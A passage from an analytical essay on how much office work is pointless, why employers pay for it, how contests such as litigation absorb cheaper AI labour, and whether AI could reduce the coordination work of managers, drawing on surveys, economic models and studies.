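The second statement is a removal test that workers carry out in their heads. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.877). Ghia and colleagues therefore combined the five into a single score of perceived pointlessness.

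Workers also rated how much they wanted an AI system to take over each task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, the wish to automate it was 0.39 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). The human involvement that workers thought necessary, also rated on a five-point scale, was 0.216 points lower (0.13 to 0.30). Both relationships are clear but fairly modest. A one-point difference in the wish to automate would take more than two and a half standard deviations of pointlessness, roughly the distance between an average task and one in the most pointless 1%.

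The 0.39 mainly reflects differences between people rating the same task, because the statistical model adjusted for which task each person was rating. A worker who finds invoicing more pointless than other workers do, for example, also tends to be keener to hand it to an AI system. The figure is weaker evidence that certain tasks are pointless to everybody. A worker's bad mood could also have affected both answers, since they were given in the same survey.

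The examples suggest that a task can feel pointless and still be useful. Processing loan applications and drafting and reviewing legal documents were among the tasks with high scores, yet a bank can't keep making new loans without processing applications. Tasks with low scores included planning fundraising events and meeting other staff to schedule lessons, so at least some of the coordination that Asana would count as "work about work" felt worthwhile to the people doing it. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording vital signs less so, although the nurse on the next shift may rely on that record.

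Ghia and colleagues write that tasks which feel meaningless may serve compliance or accountability, and that their results don't imply that anyone should eliminate those tasks. They argue that if AI systems can do such tasks reliably, an organisation can keep the function while workers spend their time on something else. They acknowledge that they measured whether workers thought automation was feasible, but did not test whether it was.

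They also found that workers preferred a fast, simple and decisive AI system for the tasks that seemed most pointless, and cared less about whether it could explain its decisions. This makes the warning more pressing. The preference is reasonable for a form that truly doesn't matter, but it could cause problems with a loan file, because a rejected applicant or a regulator may later ask why the bank made its decision.

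Ghia and colleagues did not estimate what share of tasks or hours workers find pointless, but a much larger survey measured the share of tasks that workers would like automated. Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations the same question about automation for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). Funding came from the US Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. For 46.1% of 844 tasks, the average answer was above 3 ("moderately").

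This share counts tasks rather than hours, so a task that takes an hour a month counts as much as one that fills every morning. Few tasks drew strong opinions on average, with only 7.1% averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less. When workers at least moderately wanted a task automated, 69% of their responses gave freeing up time for high-value work as a reason, and 47% cited repetitiveness. Improving the quality of the work was also cited in 47% of responses, which suggests that those workers saw some use in the task.

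Scheduling appointments with clients ranked first, and the tax preparers who rated it wanted an AI system to do it entirely. The sample included ten tax preparers, so at most ten people rated this task. About half of the top twenty tasks involved keeping records or backups. Payroll clerks wanted to hand over correcting past pay, court clerks wanted to hand over telling people when to appear, and web administrators wanted to hand over backing up applications and data. All of these tasks are worth doing, including backups, which can seem pointless until a server fails.

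The tasks that workers most wanted to keep included some that were not creative. Editors wanted to keep writing and graphic designers wanted to keep designing, but ticket agents also wanted to keep tracing lost baggage, and librarians wanted to keep cataloguing books, which follows written rules more closely than most office work. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or feared losing their jobs over, so the ranking partly reflects what people like doing.

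Workers also disagreed a great deal. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for people's backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. Two people rating the same task disagreed almost as much as two people rating different tasks. The researchers consider the 5% a real signal and note that it rises to 40% in a subset of 238 tasks. But they selected those tasks because raters agreed on them and scored them unusually high or low, so a higher figure was almost inevitable. A manager who asked two accountants which tasks to automate could easily get two different lists.

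### How many hours could people drop?

Microsoft's 57% still allows a rough calculation. Suppose that a knowledge worker spends 57% of a forty-hour week, or 22.8 hours, on communication. If the organisation could drop a quarter of that without losing anything that matters, the worker would save 5.7 hours, or 14% of the week.

The quarter is an assumption, and the answer depends entirely on it. The table shows the results for different fractions, and also for a week in which communication takes 85% of the time, as Cross reports for most knowledge workers and leaders.

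| Share of communication that could go | Hours saved if communication is 57% of the week | Hours saved if communication is 85% of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 (5.7% of the week) | 3.4 (8.5%) |
| 18% | 4.1 (10.3%) | 6.1 (15.3%) |
| 25% | 5.7 (14.3%) | 8.5 (21.3%) |
| 50% | 11.4 (28.5%) | 17.0 (42.5%) |

A quarter is towards the optimistic end of the limited evidence. Cross says that efficient collaborators reclaim 18 to 24% of their collaborative time, but most people are presumably less efficient. Asana reports that a 25-person marketing team at ClassPass, which sells access to fitness classes, cut its team meetings by 25% after adopting Asana's software. The source is a customer story on Asana's own website, and the case isn't a removal test because the team replaced some of its communication with updates in the software.

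Microsoft's 2023 survey of 31,000 workers also found that only 35% thought their colleagues would miss them in most of their meetings. This could be used to defend a much higher share, but people can need a meeting even if nobody would miss them there. Asked what makes meetings worthwhile, the same workers most often chose receiving information that helps them do their job. A written summary might let many of them skip the meeting, but somebody would still have to hold it.

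Other parts of the calculation are uncertain too. The 57% applies only to time in Microsoft's applications. If a worker spends just 30 hours a week in them and does no other communicating, dropping a quarter of the communication saves 4.3 hours instead of 5.7. But the calculation also counts all 17.2 hours outside communication as useful, and some of that time is spent on reports and slides that no one needs. If a tenth of it could be cut as well, the total saving would rise from 5.7 to 7.4 hours, or almost 19% of the week.

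A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a fifth of a typical knowledge worker's week could be cut. The 16% from Asana's narrower categories is within this range, and the 20% that Birkinshaw and Cohen's executives freed is at the top, though that figure includes delegated work. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because most of these numbers rely on people's own opinions of which work they could spare, and cutting the wrong work can lose more time than it saves. For example, a one-hour weekly meeting of six people uses 288 hours over a 48-week year. If the team cancels it and two members then spend four weeks each building something that a colleague has already built, they lose 320 hours.

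## Why would an employer pay for work that adds nothing?

A firm that pays for useless work has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. The rival can charge less and take the firm's customers, or an investor can buy the firm, stop the useless work and keep the savings. Economists therefore tend to doubt that pointless work can survive for long in a market economy, let alone take up a tenth or more of the working week. Graeber knew the objection and, in the magazine Compact's summary, saw a puzzle in it, since people expect make-work from stagnant state-run economies, not from lean capitalist firms. He took the spread of pointless jobs as evidence that the economy doesn't really follow market logic. An economist could just as easily conclude that the jobs have a use Graeber missed.

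Competition, however, acts slowly and on whole firms. Customers compare products and prices but can't see which of a firm's reports nobody reads, so a company with a popular product can keep paying for useless work for years. In *Humanocracy, Updated and Expanded*, the management writers Hamel and Zanini (2025) blame bureaucracy for the decline of the chipmaker Intel, which turned down the chance to make chips for the first iPhone and lost its lead over two decades. If they are right about the cause, competition took about twenty years to punish Intel for its bureaucracy.

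Public agencies face little competition of this kind. Competition also cannot remove a cost that every rival has to bear, or discourage work that makes money for the employer but does nothing for anyone else, like that of Graeber's tax litigator.

### Managers who gain from larger staffs

The best-known explanation comes from *Parkinson's Law*, a satirical essay by the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955), who wrote that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". He imagined an official who feels overworked. Sharing the work with a colleague would create a rival for promotion, so the official asks for two subordinates instead. They come to feel overworked too, and each gets two assistants. Seven people now do what one did before, and all of them are busy drafting papers, passing them on and correcting one another's work.

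Parkinson's evidence came from the Admiralty, which ran the British navy. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is why work will always fill up your time* (2015), the Admiralty had 2,000 officials in 1914 and 3,569 in 1928, a rise of 78%. Over the same years the number of large warships fell from 62 to 20. The number of ships is a poor measure of office work, though, because a navy that has just fought a world war has pensions to pay and equipment to dispose of. The Admiralty also had no competitors, so its growth can't show that a private company would do the same.

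A private company can still have the same problem if its managers and owners want different things. Suppose a manager's pay and rank depend partly on supervising twenty people. If the manager finds a way to do the work with fifteen, the shareholders keep the savings and the manager loses standing. Bain & Company's *The True Cost of Too Many Managers* argues that unnecessary supervisors also create work for other people, as Parkinson's officials did. Bain sells advice on reorganising companies, so it has an interest in finding that companies have too many managers.

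Owners sometimes object. Hamel and Zanini report that in 2023 frontline technical staff at Facebook worked under ten layers of management, and that the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, complained to employees about "managers managing managers". They also calculate that the number of American managers and administrators more than doubled between 1983 and 2023, while employment in other occupations grew by 44%. Parkinson would have predicted this, but it would also happen if work had become harder to coordinate.

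Even an owner who wants to cut useless work may not be able to find it. Hamel and Zanini (2016) argue in *The $3 Trillion Prize for Busting Bureaucracy* that individual contributions become harder to assess as a company adds layers and specialised departments. Managers then use substitute measures, and employees spend time arguing about targets. If sales rise by 3%, for example, nobody can say how much of the rise came from the staff newsletter, but a manager can count newsletters, so the person who writes them has a reason to write more.

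Hamel and Zanini cite a survey in which 90% of human resources chiefs thought their performance management systems did not produce accurate information. This is evidence of poor measurement, not of useless work. Poor measurement also makes it hard for a company to decide which jobs to cut, because it can't tell what each employee contributes.

### Procedures that an organisation keeps for legitimacy

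In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued instead that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders see them as signs of a properly run organisation, whether or not the procedures improve the work. Governments and donors, for example, are more willing to trust a university with money once it has a strategic plan and an evaluation system. But following every procedure strictly would get in the way of teaching, so the university keeps the procedures without making its teaching follow them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

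The theory explains how a procedure can do nothing for the work and still be worth paying for. If a bank lends only to companies with a five-year plan, the plan is worth its cost even if nobody reads it after the loan is approved. A removal test limited to the company's daily operations would show that the plan is useless, but without it the bank would refuse the company's next loan.

Meyer and Rowan did not measure how common such procedures are, but some polls that Hamel and Zanini collected fit their argument. In one, only 11% of senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in sales thought strategic planning was worth the effort. In another, 46% of senior finance professionals said their budget was a politically agreed number with no link to operational reality. Companies still plan and budget, possibly for legitimacy and possibly out of habit. An executive can also think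 the budget process is bad and still want the company to have a budget.

### Rivals whose work cancels out

Some work is valuable to an employer mainly because a rival is doing it too. Suppose two firms are disputing 100,000 euros. If neither hires a lawyer, or if both do, each can expect half. If only one hires a lawyer, it can expect 75,000 euros and the other 25,000. A lawyer costs 10,000 euros. The table shows what each firm has left after paying for any lawyer.

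| | Firm B has no lawyer | Firm B has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A has no lawyer | A: 50,000; B: 50,000 | A: 25,000; B: 65,000 |
| Firm A has a lawyer | A: 65,000; B: 25,000 | A: 40,000; B: 40,000 |

Firm A does better with a lawyer whatever B does. It gets 65,000 euros instead of 50,000 if B has no lawyer, and 40,000 instead of 25,000 if B has one. B is in the same position, so both hire lawyers. Each ends up with 40,000 euros but would have had 50,000 if neither had hired one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a symmetrical dispute like this one, it arises whenever a lawyer shifts the result by more than the lawyer costs.

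The removal test gives opposite results depending on whether one firm or both dismiss their lawyers. A loses 15,000 euros if it alone dismisses its lawyer, so the lawyer is necessary to A, but each firm gains 10,000 euros if both dismiss their lawyers at once. Competition can't eliminate this kind of work, because firms pay for it in order to compete.

Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found almost exactly this pattern in pay disputes between New Jersey local governments and their police officers and firefighters from 1978 to 1995. In each case an arbitrator had to choose either the employer's final offer or the union's. The next table gives the share of 814 cases that the employer won.

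| | Union had no lawyer | Union had a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer had no lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer had a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

Having a lawyer made a large difference when the other side had none. When both sides had one, the employer won about as often as when neither did, and the gap between 41% and 45% could easily be chance. After adjusting for the offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimated that a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. Legal fees were around $5,000 a case for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer, so the researchers estimated that hiring a lawyer paid off in disputes covering as few as five to ten employees. Unions and employers seem to have learned this, as the share of cases in which both had lawyers rose from 30% in 1978 to 67% between 1990 and 1995.

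The lawyers were not randomly assigned, so if they preferred strong cases, the figures overstate their effect. Their work was also sometimes useful to the two sides together. In the first six years, employers with lawyers made offers more than half a percentage point higher, and therefore closer to what the union wanted. Ashenfelter and colleagues suggest that the lawyers were talking their clients out of unrealistic hopes. This effect on offers later disappeared.

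A party may have to hire a lawyer even when it would rather do without. In Pittsburgh, arbitrators of civil claims awarded plaintiffs 60% of what they asked for when neither side had a lawyer, and 82% when only the plaintiff had one. After paying the lawyer the usual third of the award, the plaintiff would keep 55%, slightly less than without one. But when only the defendant had a lawyer, the plaintiff got 24%, and when both did, the plaintiff would keep 43% after the fee. A plaintiff who expects the defendant to hire a lawyer therefore does better to hire one too.

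Rivals can sometimes agree to do without this kind of work. Some unions and employers, for example, write into their contracts a fast form of arbitration that usually bars lawyers. Such agreements are easier to reach for parties who will deal with each other again than for two drivers who have just collided.

Marketing and lobbying can work in the same way. Two soft-drink makers might each spend 10 million euros to win the other's customers and end up with the market shares they started with. But the campaigns cancel out completely only if the total at stake is fixed. Advertising can attract new customers or tell people about a better product, and lobbyists on opposite sides of a bill may give legislators facts they would otherwise lack. How much of this work cancels out is therefore much less certain than in the New Jersey disputes.

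### What happens when AI makes the contested work cheap?

If AI cut the cost of a lawyer's work in the first table from 10,000 euros to 1,000, and nothing else changed, each firm would keep 49,000 euros instead of 40,000. The two firms together would waste 2,000 euros instead of 20,000. But they could respond by buying more legal work.

A well-known model of contests by the economist Gordon Tullock shows how the saving can disappear. Suppose each firm's expected share of the 100,000 euros equals its share of all the pages filed. At a cost of 100 euros a page, each firm does best to file 250 pages if the other does the same, and each spends 25,000 euros. AI then reduces the cost to 10 euros a page. If both firms still filed 250 pages, each would spend only 2,500 euros. But a firm that filed 500 would increase its share from a half to two thirds, gaining almost 16,700 euros for an extra 2,500.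 Its rival would also file more, and they would settle at 2,500 pages each, ten times as many as before, with each firm again spending 25,000 euros.

In general, if the prize is V and a page costs c, each firm files V/(4c) pages and spends V/4, whatever a page costs. This exact result depends on pages winning money in proportion to their number. Spending would fall if extra pages soon stopped persuading anyone, or if the court set a page limit. The model also leaves out the burden on the judge, who has ten times as much to read.

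American health insurance is an early real example. Insurers often won't pay for a treatment unless the doctor gets their approval first, a procedure called prior authorisation. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) describes an "automation arms race", in which insurers automate cost control and doctors and hospitals automate their countermeasures. In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) brought together senior people from insurers, health systems, technology companies and government. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) concludes that AI may make each request cheaper for the organisation handling it, but has not lowered the cost of the system as a whole. Several participants had seen "bot wars", in which automated replies multiplied the messages about a single request.

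This is testimony from a workshop, and PHTI gives no count of the messages. PHTI also describes a more hopeful trial, in which a tool from the pharmacy benefit manager Optum Rx reportedly cut appeals at the Cleveland Clinic by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%. Many denials come from clerical mismatches that neither side wants. AI can remove those without setting doctors and insurers against each other, but it is less likely to settle cases where the two disagree about the treatment.

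American courts supply better numbers. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. The share in which people represented themselves had long been about 11%, but rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was concentrated in case types that depend on formulaic documents. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork...*, the study also found that in the second quarter of 2025, self-represented plaintiffs generated 158% more court filings and other docket entries in the first 180 days than before AI, while outcomes hardly changed.

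Defendants have to answer these filings. A partner at Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers, says in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that every litigator in her office is handling at least one case against a self-represented plaintiff. So cheaper documents have created more work for lawyers, at least for now. Unlike in Tullock's model, much of the growth comes from new plaintiffs rather than from old rivals filing more. Some of these plaintiffs may have good claims they couldn't afford to bring before, and hearing those claims isn't waste.

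### How much of the cost is waste?

Hamel and Zanini give the largest estimate of unnecessary bureaucracy. They count 29.1 million managers, supervisors and administrators in the United States in 2023, with total pay of more than $3.1 trillion, and assume that organisations could do without half of them. They then add the time that everyone else spends on the paperwork these people create. In a 2014 Australian survey by Deloitte, non-managers spent 16% of their time complying with internal rules. If 119 million American workers spent the same share, it would equal 19 million full-time jobs, and Hamel and Zanini assume that half of this work is useless too. That makes about 24 million people. If each produced an average worker's output instead of nothing, American GDP would rise by about $4.8 trillion.

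The $3.1 trillion is a measured cost, but the estimate of waste depends on the two assumptions. In their 2016 version, Hamel and Zanini mention that the Deloitte survey classed only 12 to 24% of internal rules as unnecessary or of low value. They chose 50% because they thought executives underestimated the burden and because polls show widespread dissatisfaction with office procedures. Using 18%, the midpoint of Deloitte's range, lowers the $4.8 trillion to about $3.4 trillion. Also assuming that only a tenth of managers and administrators are surplus lowers it to $1.1 trillion.

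Hamel and Zanini defend the assumption about managers by pointing to successful companies that have very few, such as the steelmaker Nucor and the Dutch home-care provider Buurtzorg. Hamel admits in *Reversing the productivity slump* (2021) that such companies are rare. They may also differ from their rivals in other ways. In 2014 Nucor earned more than ten times as much per employee as US Steel, but it made its steel mostly from scrap in electric furnaces, while US Steel relied largely on blast furnaces.

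The management professors Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein reply in *Why Managers Matter* that nearly bossless companies are few and "not generally or demonstrably better" than others. *Can bossless management work?*, a mostly favourable review in strategy+business, says that Foss and Klein attack something close to a straw man. Hamel and Zanini do want to keep half of the managers, but a handful of unusual companies can't show that every hospital, bank and ministry could do without the other half.

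Studies of American health administration use firmer data. In *Health Care Administrative Costs in the United States and Canada, 2017* (2020), Himmelstein, Campbell and Woolhandler used government reports, hospital accounts, surveys of doctors and employment data. They found that insurers and providers in the United States spent $812 billion on administration, or 34.2% of health spending, compared with 17% in Canada. Administrative spending per person was $2,497 in the United States and $551 in Canada.

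This too measures cost, but the comparison with Canada gives some idea of the waste, since Canada runs a health system with much less administration. Himmelstein told PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for a single public insurer, that the extra American spending buys "sky-high profits and useless paperwork". Nonprofit Quarterly's *One-Third of US Healthcare Costs Cover Administration, Study Finds* (2020) notes that he and Woolhandler have long advocated such a system. Not all of the gap is waste if some American paperwork does a job that Canada does in other ways, such as by setting hospital budgets. PHTI cites an estimate of $266 billion a year for waste from administrative complexity, about a third of the $812 billion.

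Prior authorisation shows why the distinction matters. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) measured its effects using Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, which assigns many people on low incomes to drug plans at random. They found that requiring approval for a drug reduced its use by 26.9%. About half of the affected patients took a related drug instead, and the other half took nothing. Brot and colleagues estimate that these rules saved $96 in drug spending per person per year and cost about $10 in paperwork, so the paperwork is well worth it for whoever pays for the drugs.

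It is unclear whether society gains. Brot and colleagues estimate that the missed drugs were worth between $56 and $207 a year to patients, and could not tell whether patients' health got better or worse. They also point out that the insurer learns from a doctor's willingness to fill in the form, because a doctor will take the trouble only for a patient who really needs the drug. If an AI system fills in the form in seconds, the insurer loses that signal, though it still receives the medical facts.

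Government rules are another reason to pay for work that adds nothing to a firm's products. Every rival has to obey them, so competition doesn't remove the work. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimated the wages spent on compliance by combining data on the occupations in individual workplaces with descriptions of what people in each occupation do. Between 2002 and 2014, compliance took up 1.34% of the average firm's wage bill on a narrow definition and 3.33% on a broad one, and the total was as much as $239 billion in 2014. According to NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*, the broad definition includes corporate tax compliance, and both measures grew by less than a tenth over the period. In the published version of the study, Trebbi and Zhang found that firms with around 500 employees spent the largest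 share of their wages on compliance, 47% higher than the share at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the U.S* (2022), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cautions that these figures cover compliance only in a narrow sense. They also exclude spending on outside lawyers and accountants, but the Cato Institute's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* cites industry surveys in which outside advisers made up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing.

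Trebbi and colleagues measured cost but not waste. A factory would pay the same wages for recording its emissions whether the records prevented poisoning or nobody read them. Government rules are probably not the main source of office paperwork, since employees in Deloitte's Australian survey spent about twice as much time on their employers' own rules as on rules from outside.

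## What do meetings, reports and managers do for coordination?

Much office work exists only because people divide their work. An architect who designs a small house alone needs no status reports. If one person designs the structure, another the wiring and a third the plumbing, somebody has to make sure the pipes don't run through the beams. This checking adds nothing to any of the three designs, but the house may be unusable without it.

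The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that costs of this kind explain why firms exist. The three designers could work as independent contractors, but they would have to find one another, agree a price for every change and enforce their contracts. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) summarises Coase as arguing that firms expand when directing people internally is cheaper than buying the same work on the market. A manager who decides where the pipes go therefore costs money but also saves the expense of three sets of negotiations.

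Economists since Adam Smith have stressed that market size limits how far people can specialise. A village, for example, can't keep a heart surgeon busy. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit. A hospital could split a patient's care among ten experts, each better at one part of it than any generalist, but the benefit of adding the tenth might be smaller than the cost of keeping the other nine informed. On this view, companies need coordination because their workers specialise. A company could avoid most of its meetings by having everyone do every job, but they would probably do the work badly.

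In Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies, published in 2000, managers are useful more for what they know than for carrying messages. Workers handle the common problems themselves and pass the unusual ones up. If ten insurance clerks each meet one difficult claim a day, a single senior colleague can deal with all ten, and the firm doesn't have to train every clerk for cases they rarely see.

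### How the cost grows with the number of people

A channel is any regular contact between two people, such as a weekly call, that takes a fraction c of each person's time. If all n people in a group talk to one another, each has n − 1 channels and spends c(n − 1) of their time on them. In a reporting tree, everyone except the head has one boss, so there are only n − 1 channels in total. Each channel takes time from two people, so the average person spends 2c(n − 1)/n of their time on channels. The table shows the results if c is 2%.

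| People | Channels if everyone talks to everyone | Share of each person's time | Channels in a tree | Average share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4% | 2 | 2.7% |
| 9 | 36 | 16% | 8 | 3.6% |
| 25 | 300 | 48% | 24 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 98% | 49 | 3.9% |

If talking to each colleague takes 2% of a person's time, fifty people who all talk to one another have as much time left for other work, in total, as one person working alone. Such a group gets the most other work done with 25 or 26 members, and anyone who joins after that takes more time from colleagues than they contribute. If the fifty people are organized in a hierarchy and each talks only to their manager and direct reports, they have the time of about 48 people left.

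In a tree, some people spend much more time on coordination than the average. If one boss had 49 subordinates, the boss would spend 98% of the week on them. If the boss instead had seven team leaders, each with six people under them, the boss and the leaders would have seven channels each, which would take 14% of their time. The other 42 people would spend 2%. But a designer who needed something from a programmer in another team would have to go through both team leaders and the boss. That would take four conversations instead of one, and each could delay the request or lose a detail.

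Meetings and reports save time by reaching several people at once. Suppose nine people each have five minutes of news for all the others. If they talk in pairs, they need 36 ten-minute conversations, which take 12 hours of their combined working time. A single 45-minute meeting takes 6.75 hours. If each person instead spends ten minutes writing a note and two minutes reading each colleague's, the total is 3.9 hours, but nobody can interrupt to point out that two plans clash, as they could in a meeting.

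Surveys that count those 6.75 hours as overhead leave out the 12 hours of conversation that the meeting replaced. But the meeting saves that much time only if everyone needs all the news. If each person's news matters to just two colleagues, separate five-minute conversations take 3 hours in total, less than half the meeting's total.

### What managers add

Economists have measured how much difference managers make, though mostly in jobs that need little coordination. In *The Value of Bosses* (2012), Lazear, Shaw and Stanton used records from a large service company whose computers timed every customer transaction. The data covered 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses between 2006 and 2010. Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so the researchers could compare the same worker's speed under different bosses.

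Lazear and colleagues found that replacing a boss at the tenth percentile of quality with one at the ninetieth raised a team's output by about as much as adding one worker to a team of nine. They also estimate that a typical boss contributes the same as 1.75 typical workers, which roughly matches the gap in pay. The second figure is less secure because the researchers had no teams without a boss for comparison.

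Members of these teams had no obvious need to deal with one another, and the bosses mostly taught and motivated them. So the study is good evidence that bosses can earn their pay, but weak evidence about coordination.

In *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, Minni (2024) followed more than 200,000 white-collar workers at a consumer goods multinational for ten years. She defined good managers as the 29% who had reached management youngest. The company regularly moved managers between teams, for reasons that seem unrelated to the workers in them. Workers who got a good manager in such a move later made 30% more sideways transfers to other jobs in the company. Sales staff in India who got a good manager had 27% higher sales within four years.

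Workers who lost a good manager did not suffer a comparable setback, which suggests that the good managers had helped people find jobs that suited them and not merely pushed them harder. Minni also reports that pay was 30% higher after seven years, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Workers rose by an extra quarter of a salary grade, and a grade is worth 20 to 30%, so the gain should be under 8% unless most of it came from raises within grades. The abstract of the 2026 version mentions large gains but gives no percentages.

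*What Do Managers Do?*, a review by Benson and Shaw (2025), helps explain why the evidence on coordination is thin. It distinguishes managers of people, who mainly hire, train and keep staff who work independently, from managers of projects, who plan and monitor work that has to fit together. Many of the studies it reviews come from workplaces where each person's output is easy to measure, and those workplaces usually need the least coordination.

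One experiment they cite tests coordination more directly. Just suggesting that a team choose a leader made it easier for the team to coordinate and more likely that it would complete its task. The leader came from within the team, so the result supports having someone coordinate but doesn't show that a company needs a permanent manager to do it.

Benson and Shaw also describe evidence that software could do some of this work better. In a study of enterprise software teams, managers matched people to jobs better than chance, but an algorithm generally proposed better matches. Managers also sometimes have a reason to match people badly. Another study found that they hid their best performers to avoid losing them to other teams.

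### Could an AI model of the company replace the hierarchy?

The boldest case for removing managers is an essay by Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) dates the essay to 31 March 2026, a few weeks after Dorsey cut about 40% of Block's staff, so he had that decision to defend.

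Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, argue that hierarchy is a way of routing information between people who can take in only so much of it. They say that a leader can effectively manage between three and eight people. Their example is the Roman army, which grouped soldiers into units of 8, 80 (a century), 480 (a cohort) and about 5,000 (a legion). The commander at each level gathered information from below and passed decisions down. By their own figures, though, a century had ten of the smallest units and a legion had ten cohorts, which is more than the eight they say a leader can manage. Smaller groups require more layers of command, which slow the flow of information.

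Companies have tried to escape this trade-off by removing managers. Dorsey and Botha say that Spotify went back towards conventional management as it grew, Zappos lost many staff, and Valve's flat structure was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. They think these experiments failed to solve the problem because the companies had nothing powerful enough to replace managers in carrying information.

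They believe that AI can now collect and relay information in place of managers. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, code, designs and plans are already recorded. An AI system that reads all of these records could keep an up-to-date model of the company, and anyone could ask it what other teams are building, what is stuck and where the resources are.

The channel arithmetic gives the proposal some support. If each of fifty people has one channel to the system and none to a boss, communication takes 2% of their time instead of an average of 3.9%. This saves a modest number of hours but could greatly reduce delay, because the designer's request no longer has to pass through three other people. If the system can read the work directly, nobody has to write updates either, which saves more time.

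Dorsey and Botha would keep three roles:

- Individual contributors build and run a particular part of the system.
- Directly responsible individuals own a problem that cuts across teams, for example the loss of merchants in one market segment, perhaps for 90 days. They can draw on people from several teams.
- Player-coaches do technical work themselves and also help the people around them to develop.

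People would therefore still do much of what managers do now, even though Dorsey and Botha propose to abolish a permanent layer of managers. The responsible individuals would look after strategy and priorities, and the player-coaches would do the teaching that seems to have mattered in the service company. People would also make ethical and high-stakes decisions and deal with novel situations.

Dorsey and Botha's plan is weakest where the information isn't in the records. The project coordinator who went round on Thursdays heard about some delays only because she asked. A manager who hides a star performer from other teams would have just as much reason to hide that person from the company's AI system. Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that people notice things the system can't, such as whether colleagues trust each other, but somebody still has to pass on what those people notice.

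Good information also doesn't settle a conflict. Two responsible individuals may want the same three engineers in the same month, and both may be right about the value of their projects. The system can show each of them the other's plans, but somebody still needs the authority to decide who gets the engineers.

Dorsey and Botha admit that parts of the scheme will probably break before they work.

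### How far could the cost of coordination fall?

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, offers a model of what happens if AI takes over most of a manager's coordination but not all of it. Farach is at Microsoft and writes in a personal capacity. Each subordinate takes up a fraction c of the manager's time:

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the fraction without AI, K is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination, and γ is how effective that AI is. As K grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and c approaches the floor, f. A manager can supervise at most 1/c people, so this number cannot exceed 1/f however much AI the firm uses. If f is zero, the number can keep growing as K grows.

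In one of Farach's examples, c₀ is 0.3, f is 0.06 and γ is 1. The next table applies these values to a firm with 1,000 workers. The number of managers, including managers of managers, is about 1,000/(S − 1), where S is the number of people each manager can supervise.

| Amount of AI (K) | Time per subordinate, with floor | People per manager, with floor | Managers needed, with floor | Managers needed, no floor |
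|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.3 | 429 | 429 |
| 1 | 18% | 5.6 | 220 | 176 |
| 9 | 8.4% | 11.9 | 92 | 31 |
| 99 | 6.2% | 16.0 | 67 | 3 |
| No limit | 6% | 16.7 | 64 | 0 |

With the floor, the first nine units of AI replace 337 managers, but unlimited further AI replaces only another 28. A firm that extrapolated from its early progress would badly overestimate how many managers it could eventually do without. Farach cites a study of more than 3,100 American public companies that had fewer layers of management after they adopted AI. This result fits both columns, which diverge clearly only later.

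Nobody has measured the minimum share of a manager's time that each employee takes, and the example's 6% is an assumption. Munis reports that Meta's AI team has fifty employees per manager. In the model, that is possible only if each employee takes at most 2% of the manager's time, a third of the assumed minimum. The real minimum for that kind of work may be lower, or Meta's engineers may be coordinating among themselves without their manager.

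Farach thinks the floor consists of important decisions whose options a firm can't easily test first. A newspaper can use AI to draft routine stories, but an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested one. Easier testing makes this category smaller. If AI can build two versions of a web page in an hour, a company can test both instead of guessing which will work better, but it can't test a merger with a rival before committing to it.

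People may keep making such decisions because the facts do not exist yet, because the decision takes better judgement than AI systems have, or because someone has to be accountable for it. The model represents all of these reasons with one number, although better AI could reduce the need for human judgement without necessarily changing who is accountable.

The best evidence Farach cites on judgement is a benchmark of choices in software and research projects. AI models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21% of the time when revealing that evidence would take substantial further work. The benchmark can't show that this part of the floor is permanent, because it has no human score for comparison and training improved the models' results.

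The floor also limits the size of a team only if each extra person brings extra decisions. An editor who must approve every reporter's risky stories will run out of time as the team grows, but a manager who makes one big decision per project can do so whether the team has six people or sixty.

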